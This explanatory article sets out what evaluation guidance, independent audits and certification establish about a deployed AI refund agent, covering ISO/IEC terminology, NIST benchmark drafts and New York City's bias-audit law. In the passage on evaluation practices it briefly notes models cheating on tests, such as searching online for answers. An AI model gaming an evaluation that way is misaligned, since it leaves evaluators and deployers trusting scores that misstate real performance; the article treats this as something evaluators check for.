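# AI evaluation guidance, independent audits and certification: what each can establish about a deployed system

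## What guidance, audits and certificates are

Evaluation guidance, audits and certificates are three ways to support a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system works as it should. Evaluation guidance is a published document that recommends how to measure a system. It is usually voluntary and usually has no pass mark, which is a minimum result, set before testing, for meeting a requirement. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a report of findings. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, management system or person meets named requirements, made by a third party (a body independent of both the supplier and the user).

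Take an invented product. A software company sells a customer-service agent, a program built on a language model that answers shoppers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to $200. A retailer runs the agent on its website. On its sales page the software company might write any of these sentences:

- "We evaluated our agent following NIST guidance."
- "Our agent is independently audited."
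- "Our agent is certified."

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes documents such as NIST AI 800-2, a guideline on benchmark testing. By citing NIST, the vendor claims that it ran some tests and consulted a NIST document when choosing its methods. The retailer does not learn which tests the vendor ran, which version of the agent it tested, which recommendations it skipped, or how well the agent performed. A vendor could truthfully make this claim even if its agent got a third of its test refunds wrong.

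A vendor that describes its agent as "independently audited" is claiming that an outsider did the audit. That claim would be true even if the findings were bad, and it omits the auditor's criteria and whether the auditor examined the agent or only the vendor's paperwork. A vendor that says "certified" is claiming more, namely that somebody reached a favourable conclusion and issued a statement saying so. The retailer still has to find out who that was, what the requirements were, which version they applied to and whether the statement is valid today.

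### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Standard terms for these distinctions long predate customer-service agents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish them in ISO/IEC 17000, whose current edition defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). The process can also show that the object does not fulfil them.

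ISO/IEC classes assessments by who carries them out. When the software company tests its own agent, that is a first-party activity. This is still true if it hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. When the retailer tries the agent out before buying, that is a second-party activity, because the retailer has an interest as a user. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and consumer protection regulators in this class, because they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being assessed. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so a certification body that charges the software company a fee can still be a third party.

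"Testing", "inspection" and "audit" have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, for example the share of 1,000 scripted refund requests that the agent handles correctly. An inspector examines the object and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. An auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets the requirements. The requirements must exist before the audit starts, because the auditor needs them to know what information to gather.

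A test, an inspection or an audit does not produce a certificate by itself. Somebody must still review whether the work was suitable and sufficient, decide whether it demonstrated that the object fulfils the requirements, and issue a statement, which is called attestation. According to a draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, the guidelines on assessment schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025), these steps need separating because a laboratory's report that items passed its tests concerns only those items, while the statement can cover the entire object. The agent was tested on 1,000 scripted conversations, but the statement could cover every conversation that shoppers will have with it, so the reviewer has to judge whether the scripted conversations adequately represent the real ones.

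The term for an attestation depends on who issues it. A first party's attestation is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certification, while a second party's has no special name. A vendor that "self-certifies" its agent has therefore made a declaration. Declarations can carry legal weight. For example, the CE marking on some products sold in the European Union is based on one. However, an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

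Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a laboratory, inspection body or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. A laboratory's accreditation for testing payment terminals does not cover testing language models. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, gives a separate standard for each activity: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17020 for inspection, 17021-1 for certifying management systems and 17065 for certifying products. Accreditation bodies work under ISO/IEC 17011.

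### Models, systems, management systems and companies

An assessment's findings apply to what was assessed and do not necessarily hold for anything else. The software company probably licenses its language model from somebody else. A test of that model might show that it follows instructions well and refuses to reveal personal data. The deployed system also includes the vendor's instructions, the refund tool, the retailer's order database and returns policy, and the staff who take over difficult conversations. If the retailer loads an outdated returns policy, even a model with excellent test results will give shoppers wrong answers.

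A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for one that deals with AI. An auditor of the vendor's management system would look for things like a risk assessment and a complaints procedure, and might never interact with the agent. Some assessments cover a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes company-wide audits of leading AI developers' safety and security practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides internal audits into model, system and governance levels. At the model level, an auditor would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful outputs when someone is trying to defeat them.

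Standards writers disagree about how much a management-system certificate shows about a product. The drafting notes to ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of guidance on certifying AI systems, record an argument over "joint certification", in which one scheme would cover both the AI system and the organisation behind it. Supporters thought the combination gave the strongest grounds for trust. Others objected that many product certificates already include checks on the producer's management system, so a new label would only confuse buyers. Another group did not want to rely on management systems at all, because an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and its standards may be lower than others would accept.

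That last objection is serious for the retailer, because two vendors could hold the same management-system certificate while one tolerates five times as many wrong refunds as the other. The retailer therefore cannot learn the agent's error rate from the certificate. Unlike a product test, though, the certificate is some evidence that the vendor will check its next version properly, since orderly procedures make that more likely.

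Even after an assessor has chosen to assess the deployed system, it is hard to define what that system includes. ISO/IEC give some reasons in a proposal for a further standard, numbered 26741: AI systems may adapt, their performance depends on data, their outputs are probabilistic, and software, models, data and surroundings interact in complex ways. Without a common framework, assessors have described AI systems inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal is at an early stage, and ISO/IEC (2026) record it at stage 10.60, the close of voting on a new project, on 16 July 2026.

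### Turning a recommendation into a requirement

Suppose a guidance document advises testers to "consider reporting uncertainty". This is sensible because a score from a sample of conversations is only an estimate. But a vendor that considers it and decides against it has still followed the advice, so the lack of uncertainty in its report doesn't show an assessor that it breached the guidance.

In standards, "should" indicates a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 contains no "shall" because it only gives guidelines. Rewriting the advice as "the report shall state a 95% confidence interval for the share of refund requests handled correctly" gives an assessor something to check. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate.) But this requirement applies only to the report,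 so a vendor could meet it by stating the interval even if its agent handled half of refund requests wrongly.

A requirement on the agent itself needs a numerical pass mark, as in "the agent shall handle at least 95% of refund requests correctly". It also needs a method that fixes how many requests the tester uses, where they come from and who decides what counts as correct, and a rule for reading the result. Suppose the agent handles 960 of 1,000 requests correctly. The measured rate is 96%, and the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's formula, runs from about 94.6% to 97.0%. The agent passes if the rule compares the measured rate with the pass mark, but fails if the rule requires the lower end of the interval to reach 95%. Somebody has to choose the rule before the test, because otherwise the vendor can wait for the result and choose the rule that its agent passes.

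The draft of 17067 advises writing requirements in terms of results where applicable, with "limiting values and tolerances". ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), draft guidance for people who write standards (final edition: ISO/IEC, 2026), adds that a method for one activity, such as a test method, is not a methodology for demonstrating conformity. It also advises keeping requirements, test methods and assessment rules separate. A regulator can then demand a third-party certificate while a customer accepts the vendor's declaration against the same requirements. A guideline on measurement can supply the test method, but the requirements and assessment rules have to come from elsewhere.

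ISO/IEC's vocabulary also allows general requirements, such as "safe to use" or "fit for intended purpose", which an inspector may assess by professional judgement without using a number. A certificate can therefore have no numerical pass mark, and for some properties of an AI system this may be the best kind available. But the draft of 17067 warns that when a scheme leaves the details to the bodies that apply it, their demonstrations can differ significantly. The retailer would then be relying on one assessor's judgement.

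### What a complete certification claim contains

A certification scheme is the set of rules that fixes the requirements, test methods, decision, certificate and follow-up checks for one kind of certificate. The 2024 draft on AI systems is meant for people who design such schemes. It is now numbered ISO/IEC 42007, and a joint group from ISO's conformity-assessment committee and the ISO/IEC committee on AI is developing it. ISO/IEC (2026) issued it as a Draft International Standard in August 2026 and list it as in the enquiry phase with ISO members. Germany's public enquiry runs until 3 November. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027. The finished document will be guidance, so a vendor will be able to have an agent certified to a scheme built with its help, but not to ISO/IEC 42007 itself.

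An annex to the 2024 draft lists what a certificate for an AI system can contain. The table shows that list next to the parts of a complete certification claim, with invented entries for the customer-service agent. The committee may change the annex before publication.

| Part of the claim | Invented entry for the agent | In the 2024 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Agent 4.2, with its language model and refund tool, each by version number | Name and unique identification of the AI system |
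| Intended use | Order and refund queries in English, refunds up to $200; no use for credit decisions | Purpose, intended users and uses, and excluded uses where relevant |
| Requirements | Clauses 4 to 7 of a named document, 2026 edition | Name and publication date |
| Pass mark | Lower end of the 95% interval at or above 95% correct | Absent |
| Method | 2,000 requests that the laboratory draws at random from real traffic | Absent, though the annex includes the name of the scheme |
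| Assessor and its competence | A named certification body with accreditation for this kind of product | Names and contact details; accreditation status if applicable |
| Decision | The agent fulfils the requirements; signature of the person responsible | Signature and identity of the issuer |
| Date and expiry | 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 | Date of issue, date of expiry and any period of validity |
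| Surveillance | A new test every three months and after any change of model | Deadline for any further assessment |
| Withdrawal | The body suspends the certificate after a failed test and updates a public register | Absent |

A certificate could contain everything in the annex and still not show how well the agent had to perform or how well it did. The retailer would need the scheme's documents to find the required performance and the test report to find the actual results. It would also need to check which properties the scheme covers. The draft lists 25 that a scheme might include, from accuracy and privacy to truthfulness and verifiability, but its drafters thought it highly likely that schemes would at first select only a small number. An agent could therefore be certified for security without having been examined for bias.

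Under the draft, a body that certifies products can show its competence through accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, or its own declaration. A scheme owner can require accreditation, but the word "certified" alone does not imply it.

Surveillance means repeating assessment activities so that the statement of conformity stays valid. If the object stops fulfilling the requirements, the issuing body can suspend the statement, which restricts it temporarily, or withdraw it. ISO/IEC tie the need for surveillance partly to whether the object can change significantly over time, and an agent can change whenever its vendor edits the instructions or replaces the model. Scheme rules can therefore state how far a provider may alter the object before it needs a new assessment. The 2024 draft for AI systems left that limit unresolved. Its section on vulnerabilities, patches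 and updates contains a note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this", followed by the question of how large a change could be before the system was no longer the same one.

### The dispute over "audit" and "assurance"

Not all writers on AI follow ISO/IEC's vocabulary. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) separate "audit" from "assurance", a distinction borrowed from business accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance includes audits but also examines the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to lead to improvement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this.

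Kim and colleagues' division does not fit ISO/IEC's terms well. ISO/IEC give management systems and processes as examples of what an auditor can examine, so an ordinary management-system audit would fall partly under "assurance". Kim and colleagues also use "third party" differently, to mean people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include the vendor's own internal audit department, whose work ISO/IEC would class as first-party.

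Other authors draw the distinction differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines assurance as the degree of confidence an auditor has in a conclusion, which reviewers in other industries call "limited" or "reasonable". By this definition, an auditor can have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) used "assurance" as the umbrella term. Its *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides assurance into compliance assurance, which compares a system with existing standards, and risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works. CDEI complained that people used "audit" loosely for both. CDEI's division is probably the most useful of these to the retailer, because only a comparison with a standard can end in a pass or a fail.

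Researchers also use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI at the level of whole systems, set three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the system's risks as a whole. The documents readily met the third condition because of how the reviewers selected them, but they did not readily meet the first two. More than half specified no explicit role for an auditor, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that these audits more closely resemble evaluations.

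When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before people agree on criteria. Some warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) nevertheless recommends requiring audits of high-risk systems, and says an audit should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about performance and limitations. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) calls disclosure of an audit's scope and methodology critical, especially where methods vary. For the customer-service agent, this would mean publishing the auditor's criteria and the version examined next to the words "independently audited".

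## NIST's benchmark guidance: a method without a pass mark

If the customer-service vendor says it evaluated its agent "following NIST guidance", it probably means NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark, a program, often another language model, does the scoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released AI 800-2 as a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, since NIST's list of recent news on 5 December 2026 included no final version.

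CAISI calls the practices in AI 800-2 preliminary and their adoption voluntary in NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. The vendor, the retailer and an outside laboratory could all follow AI 800-2, so the vendor's claim does not establish that an outsider ran the tests. CAISI also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

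### From the objective to the report

CAISI divides the practices into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Much of the detail below comes from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which responds to each group in turn.

Under practice 1.1 the vendor defines what it wants to find out before it picks a test. "How often does the agent make the right decision on a refund request under the retailer's returns policy?" would work, because someone can score each decision as right or wrong. The vendor also has to choose whether to measure typical or extreme behaviour. CAISI notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may look at a system's best or worst behaviour, and it lists measuring the worst case as an emerging practice. An agent that decides 95% of requests correctly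 but occasionally pays the same refund ten times would do well on average accuracy but badly on worst-case behaviour.

Practice 1.2 is about choosing a benchmark that fits the objective. One risk is contamination. If the model's training data included the benchmark's questions, the model may score higher than it would on new ones. Another risk is a faulty answer key. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that a vendor of refund agents might well choose. Because of these errors, an agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks without known errors, almost all the agents scored better on predictability, which is how well an agent recognises when it is likely to fail.

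The second group of practices covers the test protocol, the full set of procedures for running the evaluation. CAISI gives four principles for designing one: comparability, cost control, external validity (how far test conditions match real ones) and performance optimisation. Optimisation means adjusting the instructions and settings until the model shows what it can do. An evaluator who skips this may mistake the effect of a badly worded prompt for a weakness in the model. But if the prompt is adjusted on the same questions that produce the final score, that score will probably overstate how well the model does on new questions.

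*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice on this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published this best-practice document in July. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The document builds on AI 800-2 and is meant for third-party evaluators. As a starting point, the network suggests that evaluators experiment by hand on two to five questions, tune the prompt and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and keep 20–30%, unseen during tuning, for the reported result. It calls failing to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

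It also advises evaluators to check an automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, keep full logs, and record the model version and the company that served the model. The company matters because the same underlying model can be run in materially different ways. Evaluators should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. Few third-party evaluators will have the money to do everything on the list, and the network does not say which items they should do first. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same document and do quite different amounts of checking.

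In the third group of practices, CAISI asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. The wording is often mild. In Practice 3.2, for instance, CAISI only advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so a vendor can follow this advice and still publish a single percentage.

The retailer could lose a lot that way. The Princeton researchers also used a language model to check the full transcripts of agents' work on τ-bench against a set of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. They could not have seen this in the accuracy scores. CAISI's draft does include releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

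### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose the vendor tests its agent on 200 refund questions and it answers 170 correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a companion report on statistics, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy, here 85%, is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The retailer cares about generalised accuracy, because its shoppers will ask questions that are not among the vendor's 200.

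The simplest estimate of the uncertainty takes the standard deviation of the results and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, this gives:

- standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.025
- 95% interval = 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.025 ≈ 0.80 to 0.90

The agent's generalised accuracy is therefore plausibly between about 80% and 90%. Wilson's formula gives almost the same range, 79.4% to 89.3%. If the vendor had followed the network's suggested split, it would have kept only 40 to 60 of its 200 questions for the final score. At 85% correct, the interval would extend 9 to 11 percentage points on either side of the score. The network says that its percentages are rules of thumb, and that an evaluator with a very large set of questions need not use most of them for tuning.

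Benchmark accuracy needs a different calculation because the questions are fixed and only the agent's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the agent always gets 160 of the questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85%, but scores would vary by chance, with about 95% of runs scoring between 83% and 87%.

If the vendor ran every question five times and averaged the results, that range would shrink to about 84% to 86%. The interval for generalised accuracy would barely narrow, to roughly 80.5% to 89.5%, because most of its width comes from having only 200 questions. The vendor would need about 800 questions to halve it. A vendor that wants to look precise can therefore mislead readers about accuracy on shoppers' requests by running the same questions many times and quoting the narrow range, which is correct only for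 those 200 questions.

Keller and colleagues tried several methods of analysis on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). According to NIST's summary of the report, the simple calculation gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If two vendors' agents differed in this way, the retailer could conclude that one was better on the test questions, but not that it would be better with shoppers.

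Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators add the generalised linear mixed model to their tools. In its simplest form, it relates the chance of a correct answer to the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the method gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy. It needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

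The question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were also only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The retailer should therefore be wary if the vendor stresses that its agent passed a set of "difficult" refund requests, because they may have been chosen for being difficult for people rather than for an AI agent.

All these intervals depend on the test questions resembling a sample from some wider set. If the vendor's staff wrote 200 tidy, one-line requests, the wider set contains only requests of that kind, so the interval of 80% to 90% does not cover a shopper who writes three rambling paragraphs about two different orders. CAISI acknowledges a version of this problem in practice 3.1, noting that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

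### Whether 85% is enough

A vendor that followed the guidance carefully might report: "Agent 4.2 made the right decision on 170 of 200 single-message refund questions in English (85%), with one attempt per question. The 95% interval for similar questions is about 80% to 90%. We did not test longer conversations." This is a good report, much better than "85% accurate" alone.

Suppose two retailers read it. One plans to have the agent draft replies for staff to check, while the other plans to let it pay refunds unsupervised. If each receives 10,000 such requests a month, each can expect about 1,500 wrong decisions, or between 1,000 and 2,000 given the interval. Staff at the first retailer would catch many of them. At the second, each mistake would either cost the company money or leave a shopper without a refund they were owed. Neither AI 800-2 nor AI 800-3 states whether 85% is acceptable.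 CAISI leaves the objective to the evaluator, and the statistics measure how precise the result is, not how much harm a mistake does. The international network excludes the interpretation of results from the scope of its document.

Leaving out a pass mark is reasonable in general guidance, because no single figure could suit a refund agent, a medical chatbot and a program that suggests film titles. Somebody else therefore has to set one, ideally before the test, as happened with the eye-disease detector described later. The network's glossary describes preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report of results before they start work with the model. The network considers this best practice. Evaluators could include a pass mark at this stage, though the network doesn't ask them to.

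The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They point out that aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets, based on the consequences of failure, before entering service, and suggest that similar thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI. They think an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone.

### Objections from Princeton and from civil rights groups

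The main complaint in the Princeton comment is that accuracy is not the same as reliability. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They scored the agents on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the gap may have changed, but their argument for measuring reliability separately does not depend on its size.

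Two refund agents could both average 85% on the 200 questions but fail in different ways. Agent A might always fail the same 30 questions, all about gift cards, while agent B has a 15% chance of failing any question on any attempt. Agent A would then answer 170 questions correctly on all five attempts. Agent B would be expected to do so on only about 89, since 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. The retailer can make agent A safer by sending gift-card requests to staff, but it has no similar remedy for agent B. An accuracy score from a single run would not show this difference.

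CAISI's stated scope partly answers this complaint. According to the comment, the draft's introduction says that it "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", and that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. An evaluator can therefore choose consistency as an objective and still follow AI 800-2. CAISI also acknowledges, in Practice 3.1, that a model's answers vary from run to run. The Princeton researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and object that CAISI treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

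They seem right about this for agents that act unsupervised, and the statistical methods already exist. Using the mixed model, Keller and colleagues compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consisted of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more from question to question, than on the logic problems. An evaluator who has repeated each question can therefore separate agent A's kind of failure from agent B's, but the vendor has no obligation to do so. The international network left agents out of its July document, partly because their reliability raises further questions of method, and it refers evaluators to the Princeton group's research.

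Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations raised a more basic objection than the choice of statistics: even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody includes it in the objective. Their letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA's) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draws on a trial in which NFHA applied the draft to language models that recommended houses to buyers, to see whether they showed racial bias or steered people towards particular areas. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when an evaluator defines what to measure.

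The organisations asked NIST to add tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact for systems in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. The first checks whether a system responds differently to otherwise identical inputs from people in different protected groups, and the second checks whether outcomes differ between those groups. The organisations also wanted monitoring after deployment, and human review alongside automated scoring. NFHA had found through manual checks that its automated scoring missed invented content and faulty prompt templates. The organisations also asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

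CAISI had said from the start that automated benchmarks would not meet every objective and that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. That is a fair answer to the request for human review and field testing. In March, NIST (2026) published AI 800-4, a report based on three workshops and a literature review. It records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring deployed systems, which suggests that the organisations had found a real gap.

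The draft's limited scope is a less convincing answer to the objection about objectives, because choosing the objective is the first practice it lists. Someone evaluating a lending system could define the evaluation's objective as measuring how accurately the system extracts income figures, follow every practice and never test for discrimination. NIST could offer advice on what to do about an unfit system, but it could not use a voluntary document to require anyone to withdraw a product.

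The Box Commons expected people to use benchmark results for certification regardless of what NIST intended. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) said evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asked NIST to address evaluation for certification.

### The draft on uplift

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801, which covers another type of evaluation and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now also used in the name of the NIST centre responsible, which changed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

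An uplift study measures whether an AI system helps people do a task better than they could with what they already had, such as an internet search. The international network's own document excludes such studies because it covers only automated evaluations. The retailer could run one by having half its staff settle refund disputes with the agent's help and half without it. The study could show a benefit or a danger that no benchmark score would reveal, since a mediocre agent may still save skilled staff a lot of time and an accurate one may lead them to stop checking its work. The retailer would still have to decide how large a difference between the two groups justified the agent's price.

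### NIST's own tests on unseen data

NIST also tests AI models itself, as it has long tested face recognition software. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which organisations can volunteer a model for testing. Other organisations supply the datasets and tasks. NIST keeps the data from developers so that no model can have trained on it. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and promises a public leaderboard of each model's scores, with measures of uncertainty.

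That makes an AITE result quite different evidence from a vendor's claim to have followed a guideline. An outsider has run a named model on a named dataset and published the score, whether or not the developer likes it. The programme is still very small, however. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that can confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
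| Checking of variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

AITE launched with results from just one model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests, but none of the first three would help the retailer choose a refund agent. The overview gives no passing score, so in ISO/IEC's terms AITE is testing without attestation. NIST measures performance, but nobody decides whether the model has met a requirement.

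In its answers to common questions, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. With 10,000 trials and an error rate of 15%, a simple 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.7 percentage points either side. But that precision applies only to genome images like those in the test, and keeping the test data secret does not extend it to other kinds of data.

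NIST also states that its reports "should not be construed or represented as endorsements" of any participant's system or product. A developer whose model appears on the leaderboard, even in first place, can truthfully advertise that NIST tested the model, but not that NIST approved it.

### What "we followed NIST AI 800-2" can establish

On its own, the sentence is only the vendor's claim, which NIST has not checked. It becomes more useful when the vendor publishes what the practices call for: the objective, the benchmark and the reasons for choosing it, the version of the agent, the settings, the number of attempts, the results with their uncertainty, and the limits of the claim. A retailer can then check whether the questions resemble its own shoppers' requests and hire someone to repeat the test. It can also notice omissions, such as a lack of Spanish tests when a quarter of its shoppers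 write in Spanish.

Even an excellent report would not show that an independent body did the evaluation, that the agent on the website today is the one evaluated, or that the agent is good enough. To judge whether it is good enough, the retailer needs its own pass mark, based on what a wrong refund costs and how many wrong refunds its staff can catch. It should set that mark before reading the vendor's score.

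## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, a company may need a bias audit before it uses software to screen job applicants in the city. In a bias audit, an outsider calculates how the software's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems, according to Wright and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

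The law requires covered employers to publish numbers, whereas a vendor can follow NIST AI 800-2 without publishing any. But neither the city nor NIST sets a pass mark.

### Which tools, auditors and data

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or employees for promotion. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. DCWP (2023) defined that phrase narrowly in its final rule. It covers only cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

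If the retailer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%, it needs an audit. A competitor that uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the interview 40% does not need one, as long as the score never overrules the other criteria, even though a low score could keep an applicant from being hired at either company.

The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. This is close to ISO/IEC's idea of a third party. However, DCWP's definition doesn't require accreditation or a professional qualification, so an auditor can be independent without having shown any competence in testing software.

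Employers must get the audit, although most lease their tools from vendors. (Illinois's audit law, covered in the next section, is aimed at developers.) Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can typically see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. DCWP's rule also lets the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

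The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning data from the tool's use on real candidates. These may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on data from others. The auditor may use test data, meaning any data that are not historical, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule does not specify how much historical data is enough.

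An employer may not use the tool if its latest audit is more than a year old. Before using it, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results on the employment section of its website. The summary covers the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their results, and the number of people whose sex, race or ethnicity the auditor did not know. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting a different selection process, though this law does not require the employer to offer one.

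### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the retailer's software selects 40 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another:

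| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |

Applicants in group A were two-thirds as likely to move forward as those in group B, even though more group A applicants did. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. In DCWP's examples, this makes 23 ratios.

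Some tools give each applicant a score instead. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But an employer may consider only the highest scorers. If a sample has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00 for both groups. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

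The figure of 0.67 is also uncertain because, like a benchmark score, it is estimated from a limited sample. With only 300 applicants, a standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.00, so the true ratio could plausibly be below one half or as high as equality. DCWP's required calculations do not include an interval.

### Why a completed audit is not a pass

Local Law 144 allows the retailer to keep using the software once the auditor has calculated the 0.67 ratio and the retailer has published it. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer with a low one to fix anything. One of DCWP's examples, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

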